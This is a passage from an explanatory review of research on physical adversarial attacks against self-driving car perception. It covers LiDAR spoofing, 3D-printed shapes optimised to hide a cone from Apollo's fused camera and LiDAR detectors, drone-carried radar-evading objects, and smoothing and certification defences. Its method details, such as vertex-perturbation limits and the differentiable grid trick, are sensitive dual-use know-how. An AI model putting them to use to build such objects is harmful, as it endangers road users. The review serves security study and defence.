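The method depends on accurate timing, so randomised firing defeats it. Sato and colleagues avoided this problem by firing pulses faster than the LiDAR does. Some false pulse then arrives during almost every measurement, whatever its timing, and moves the real point to a random distance. In an outdoor test, this made five real vehicles disappear from the output of Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

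They also simulated a car running Apollo 7.0 and approaching another vehicle at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all ten trials with three of the four sensors tested. It never crashed with the XT32. Fingerprinting is much better at preventing removal than at preventing false obstacles, because the attacker can erase only about 100 points and the rest still show the object.

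That advantage may not last either. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that tracks a car's LiDAR and aims the laser automatically. They demonstrated attacks on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, which resolves much of the earlier doubt about aiming. They also developed a removal method that uses knowledge of the sensor's scan timing and can work against fingerprinting. They still tested under controlled conditions, at night on a closed private road with a licensed driver. They ran the removal tests on a vehicle using the Autoware driving system at only 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the site.

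False obstacles remain harder to turn into an accident. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how the resulting errors would pass through a vehicle's software. They conclude that creating a false object within 5 metres is still difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors, which casts doubt on the original scenario of a false obstacle triggering emergency braking.

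Zhang and colleagues consider another approach more feasible. An attacker could create a false vehicle at medium range and keep it moving from scan to scan. The tracker would estimate its speed, and the prediction software might then extend its path into the car's lane. The car could brake to avoid the predicted collision, even though the false vehicle never came close. This requires a consistent pattern over many scans, but they believe existing equipment can produce one. Their analysis covers cars with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, as in Apollo, and excludes those in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

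## Printed objects and driving simulation: hiding an obstacle from LiDAR and camera

Unlike a laser, a printed object doesn't have to be aimed at a moving car, but its designer controls only its shape, not the individual LiDAR points.

In *Adversarial Objects*, Cao and colleagues built this restriction into their search. They took the beam directions from a real road scan, calculated where each beam would hit the object, and removed the background points behind it. They then reshaped a cube until Apollo's LiDAR software stopped detecting it. Across 45 combinations of position and orientation, they hid a 50-centimetre object in 32 and a 75-centimetre object in 23. The larger object is probably harder to hide because more beams hit it. A black-box search hid the smaller object in 28 combinations and the larger in 16. The team could also make Apollo mislabel an object, for example reporting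 a cube as a pedestrian.

The researchers 3D-printed one object at full size and drove a car with a LiDAR past it. Apollo's LiDAR software missed the object in all 36 scans, but it also missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18. The experiment didn't test a camera, which might still have recognised the object.

### One shape for two sensors

The 2021 paper addresses that gap by testing whether fusion still protects a car when one object attacks both sensors. An attacker could put stickers on an object to fool the camera and fire a laser at the LiDAR, but would have to coordinate the two attacks. Cao and colleagues instead changed the object's shape to attack both sensors, because a dent changes the object's outline and shading in the camera image and where the LiDAR's laser beams land. They did not change its colours because a strange pattern would attract attention and be harder to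 print.

The MSF-ADV method starts with a digital mesh, a surface made of small flat faces that meet at points called vertices. One mesh represents an ordinary traffic cone, a metre high and half a metre wide. The method then searches for a new shape by moving the vertices up to 2 centimetres along each axis.

At each step, the program inserts the cone into a recorded road scene, tracing laser beams to simulate the LiDAR points and rendering the cone into the camera image. A calibration matrix, which records how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other, keeps the cone in the same place in both views. The LiDAR and camera networks then process the simulated data, and the attack loss adds up their confidence that an object is there.

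The team attacked the two networks separately because Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, combine the networks' results using fixed rules that have no gradient. If neither network detects the cone, these rules can't add it back. The gradient passes back through both networks and both simulated sensors to the vertices, and the program repeatedly adjusts the mesh. It also varies the cone's angle and distance from the car so that one shape will stay undetected as the car approaches.

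To carry the gradient through Apollo's grid, the program gives each point a partial share of the eight nearest cells. For cells one unit wide, the share is

(1 − *d*₁) · (1 − *d*₂) · (1 − *d*₃)

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the distances from the point to the cell's centre along the three axes. Take a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and a cell centred at (1, 1, 0). The distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the cell's share is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The other seven cells divide up the rest. When the point moves slightly, the shares change slightly, which gives the search a gradient.

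However, the point really lies entirely inside that cell. Counting it as half a point gives the network the wrong input, and a shape that works in the search might then fail against Apollo itself. The team corrected this by replacing each distance *d* with

½ + ½ · tanh(μ · (*d* − ½))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and μ controls how steeply. The team set μ to 100, so all three distances in the example, including the 0.3, become almost exactly 0, and the cell's share rises to about 1. For the neighbouring cell centred at (0, 1, 0), the first distance is 0.8, which becomes almost 1 and reduces that cell's share to about 0.

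The attack's success depends heavily on μ. In 20 test scenes, it always succeeded with μ at 100, but only 75% of the time at 10 and 60% at 1,000. A low μ makes the description of the cells inaccurate, while a very high μ probably leaves too little gradient to guide the search.

### Results in four settings

| Setting | Sensors tested | Altered object | Ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 100 road scenes | Simulated LiDAR and camera | Missed in 91% to 100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
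| Full-size print, real vehicle | LiDAR only | Detected in 1 of 108 scans | Detected in 84 of 99 scans |
| Miniature print, laboratory | Real LiDAR and camera | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Detected at 19 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator | Simulated LiDAR and camera | 100 collisions in 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

The digital scenes came from KITTI, a public collection of road recordings. Cao and colleagues chose scenes in which the networks detected the ordinary object, then placed the altered one 7 metres ahead, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h). They counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the altered object. The attack succeeded in every scene with the traffic cone or a bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with a child's toy car, depending on the networks.

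Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, a type of black-box search, succeeded in 9%, even with twice as many attempts. The attack therefore depends on the specific shape found using the gradient, and ordinary wear on a cone is unlikely to have the same effect. Smaller changes lowered the success rate to 93% with a limit of 1 centimetre along each axis, and to 76% with half a centimetre.

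The team also asked 105 people to judge pictures of cones. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the ordinary one. About 40% therefore rejected even the ordinary cone, perhaps because its colour and shading didn't match the photograph. The comparison suggests that the altered shape doesn't look especially suspicious, though it is weaker evidence of how people would react to a real cone in the road.

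The full-size test came early in the project and used a 75-centimetre cube that looked like a rock. The researchers later lost access to the vehicle, so they never tested a full-size cone, or any full-size print against a camera. The project website describes the cube as hidden from both sensors, but the paper reports only LiDAR results for it.

The team tested both real sensors with a cone about 15 centimetres high, on a miniature road printed on A4 paper. They used an iPhone as the camera and scaled up the LiDAR measurements to match a full-size scene. All 20 positions were within a 6-centimetre square, where the networks detected the ordinary cone most reliably. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. By the team's figures, a car at 25 mph would need to detect it at least 7 metres away. The experiment shows that the altered shape still works after it is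 printed and measured by real sensors. It does not show that the shape works at the distances that matter most for braking.

In the simulation, Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road towards the cone and hit it, because neither network detected it in any frame. The 100 runs differed only slightly in the car's path and the timing of its data, so they show that this one crash was repeatable, but they are weaker evidence than crashes on 100 different roads would be.

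### From missed detections to a crash

An attack with a high success rate on individual frames doesn't always cause an accident, because the car's tracker keeps track of objects that the detector briefly misses. Two members of the fusion team, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, later studied this with attacks that hide stop signs from cameras, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The team printed signs from three earlier attacks and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away. They then fed the detection rates into a simulated driving system with a tracker, a planner and brakes.

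None of the earlier attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the best one fooled its detector 71% of the time. They worked mainly at long range, when the sign was small in the image. The detector had found the sign and the tracker was following it before the car had to brake. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances where the car must decide whether to stop, and the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%.

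MSF-ADV did better on this test than the original stop-sign attacks, since it caused collisions in a car running Apollo's full driving software. Its success rates in separate scenes are harder to interpret. With the tracker settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, the car starts tracking an object only after four detections in a row. If the networks detected the cone in 5% of frames, independently, four in a row would happen about six times in a million. But neighbouring frames look alike, so detections are likely to come in groups, and the chance that the car tracks the cone could be much higher.

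### Access, radar and rocks

MSF-ADV needs full knowledge of the target's networks. On the project website, Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker who owns the car could use the genetic algorithm instead. Its success rate was 9% after about four hours, which they suggest might improve with more time. An attacker without the car would have to use objects optimized against other networks, for which they report an average success rate of about 75%.

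That figure comes from four combinations of two LiDAR networks and two camera networks. Each combination shares a network with two of the other three, so in most of the transfer tests the attacker already knew half the target. Both LiDAR networks also came from Apollo. The result suggests that the attack could transfer to a different version of Apollo, but it is weak evidence that it would work against a company that trained its own networks on its own data. The researchers also caution against generalizing from two driving systems.

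They did not test radar, which measures distance with radio waves. They justify this by noting that ten fusion designs published at leading conferences between 2017 and 2019 all used only cameras and LiDAR. They add that an object's shape also affects radar and that radar software uses neural networks too. This is plausible, but radar is too common to leave out. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describe the combination of camera, LiDAR and radar as relatively standard for self-driving cars.

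Automatic emergency braking might also stop the car. Cao and colleagues reply that it is only a backup, that it failed in 60% of tests by the motoring organisation AAA, and that if the car stops suddenly, a car behind might still hit it. But the news article they cite for the 60% figure is about pedestrians, so the rate may be different for a cone.

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that an attacker could throw rocks or nails into the road instead. The researchers answer that these would also endanger human drivers, whereas a human can see the altered cone and the software can't. They study the cone because it reveals a fault in the software that engineers could fix. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that a criminal would choose a printed cone over a rock. An ordinary cone would also do little damage, so the attacker would have to fill it with stone or metal,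 or hide nails behind it.

### Newer fusion systems

The 2021 experiments covered only systems that use fixed rules to combine the sensors' results. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted MSF-ADV to attack two networks that learn to combine camera and LiDAR data. They inserted traffic cones into recorded scenes and counted a success when the network's confidence in a cone fell below 0.3. The adapted attack succeeded 73% of the time against DeepInteraction but only 3% against BEVFusion.

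This test didn't repeat the original method exactly, because one shape had to work across all the scenes for each network. Still, the 3% result shows that MSF-ADV doesn't defeat every fusion system. Cui and colleagues' own attack changes colour as well as shape and accounts for the earlier LiDAR scans these networks also use. It succeeded 81% of the time against BEVFusion and 100% against DeepInteraction, though they tested it only digitally and with full knowledge of the networks.

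They also tried altering the data from one sensor at a time. With an altered camera image and normal LiDAR data, DeepInteraction's average confidence in the cone fell from 0.54 to 0.05. BEVFusion's fell only from 0.44 to 0.37, but altered LiDAR data alone reduced it to 0.24. Unaltered data from one sensor therefore doesn't help much if the network has learned to rely on the other. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues also attacked learned fusion through the camera alone. Against such networks, an attacker may not need a shape that fools both sensors.

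Adding radar hasn't stopped these attacks either. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, covered pieces of cardboard with metal foil and a coloured patch. The patch interferes with the camera's detection, and the smooth foil reduces the radar signal that returns from the vehicle behind it. The attack on LiDAR relies on placing the objects at particular locations, which the team found by simulation. Drones carried two of these objects into position near a target vehicle. The attack continuously hid the vehicle from a Lincoln MKZ research car with all three sensors.

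This experiment is stronger physical evidence than the miniature cone because it used real sensors on a full-size car. But the objects hide another vehicle instead of themselves, and drones hovering in traffic seem easier to notice than a slightly misshapen cone. The experiment also doesn't show whether radar would miss a cone designed by MSF-ADV.

### Defences and guarantees for fusion

Cao and colleagues tried several existing defences against their own attack. The best, median smoothing, replaces each pixel or LiDAR point with the median of its surroundings. It reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making the networks miss the ordinary cone. Retraining a camera network on examples of the attack reduced the success rate against the bench to 69%. A quick form of adversarial training left the success rate at 95%, probably because the examples it generated during training were too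 weak.

Even 66% may be optimistic, because the team didn't redesign the attack to get around the smoothing, as other researchers had already done to bypass similar defences. The team suggests adding cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car, so that one shape would have to work from several viewpoints, but didn't test this.

Li later worked on mathematical guarantees for fusion. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, a team that included Bo Li, considered a car ahead that turns or changes its distance. They again use smoothing, but add random noise to the image and the point cloud and take the median of the resulting confidence scores. They do this at closely spaced angles, then calculate how far the median could fall at the angles in between. The calculation replaces the median, *q* = 0.5, with a lower percentile

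*q*′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − √(*M*x² / σx² + *M*p² / σp²))

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. *M*x and *M*p are the largest changes in the image and the point cloud between any angle and the nearest tested one, and σx and σp are the amounts of noise added to each. If the two ratios *M*/σ are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and *q*′ is about 0.16. The median confidence at an untested angle then can't fall below the lowest 16th-percentile score found at the tested angles. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, and it assumes that the sensor data change smoothly enough between nearby angles, which the team checked by experiment.

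They tested four detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 62 scenarios for each kind of movement. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they could guarantee that the detector would report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Detector | Sensors | Car turns up to 30° either way | Car is 10 to 15 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 27.4% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% |
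| CLOCs | Camera and LiDAR | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and LiDAR | 100% | 0% |

Fusion sometimes helped a great deal, but neither fusion system was better than the camera alone in both tests. FocalsConv could also report a turning car in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues could not guarantee in any scenario that the volume shared by its predicted box and the real car would be at least half of their combined volume. Their guarantees cover an ordinary car that turns or moves, so they don't apply to an object with an altered shape.

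### What companies reported

By 18 May 2021, Cao and colleagues had notified 31 companies developing or testing self-driving cars, and 19 had replied. Most of these were still investigating whether and how badly the attack affected them, and some had met the researchers to discuss it. The researchers had no access to the software of companies such as Waymo and GM Cruise, so they could not say whether those companies' cars were vulnerable.

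Research published since then has done little to settle the question. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception published between 2019 and 2025. Only a few examined attacks on fusion, and the reviewers list the shortage of real-world tests among the field's main gaps.
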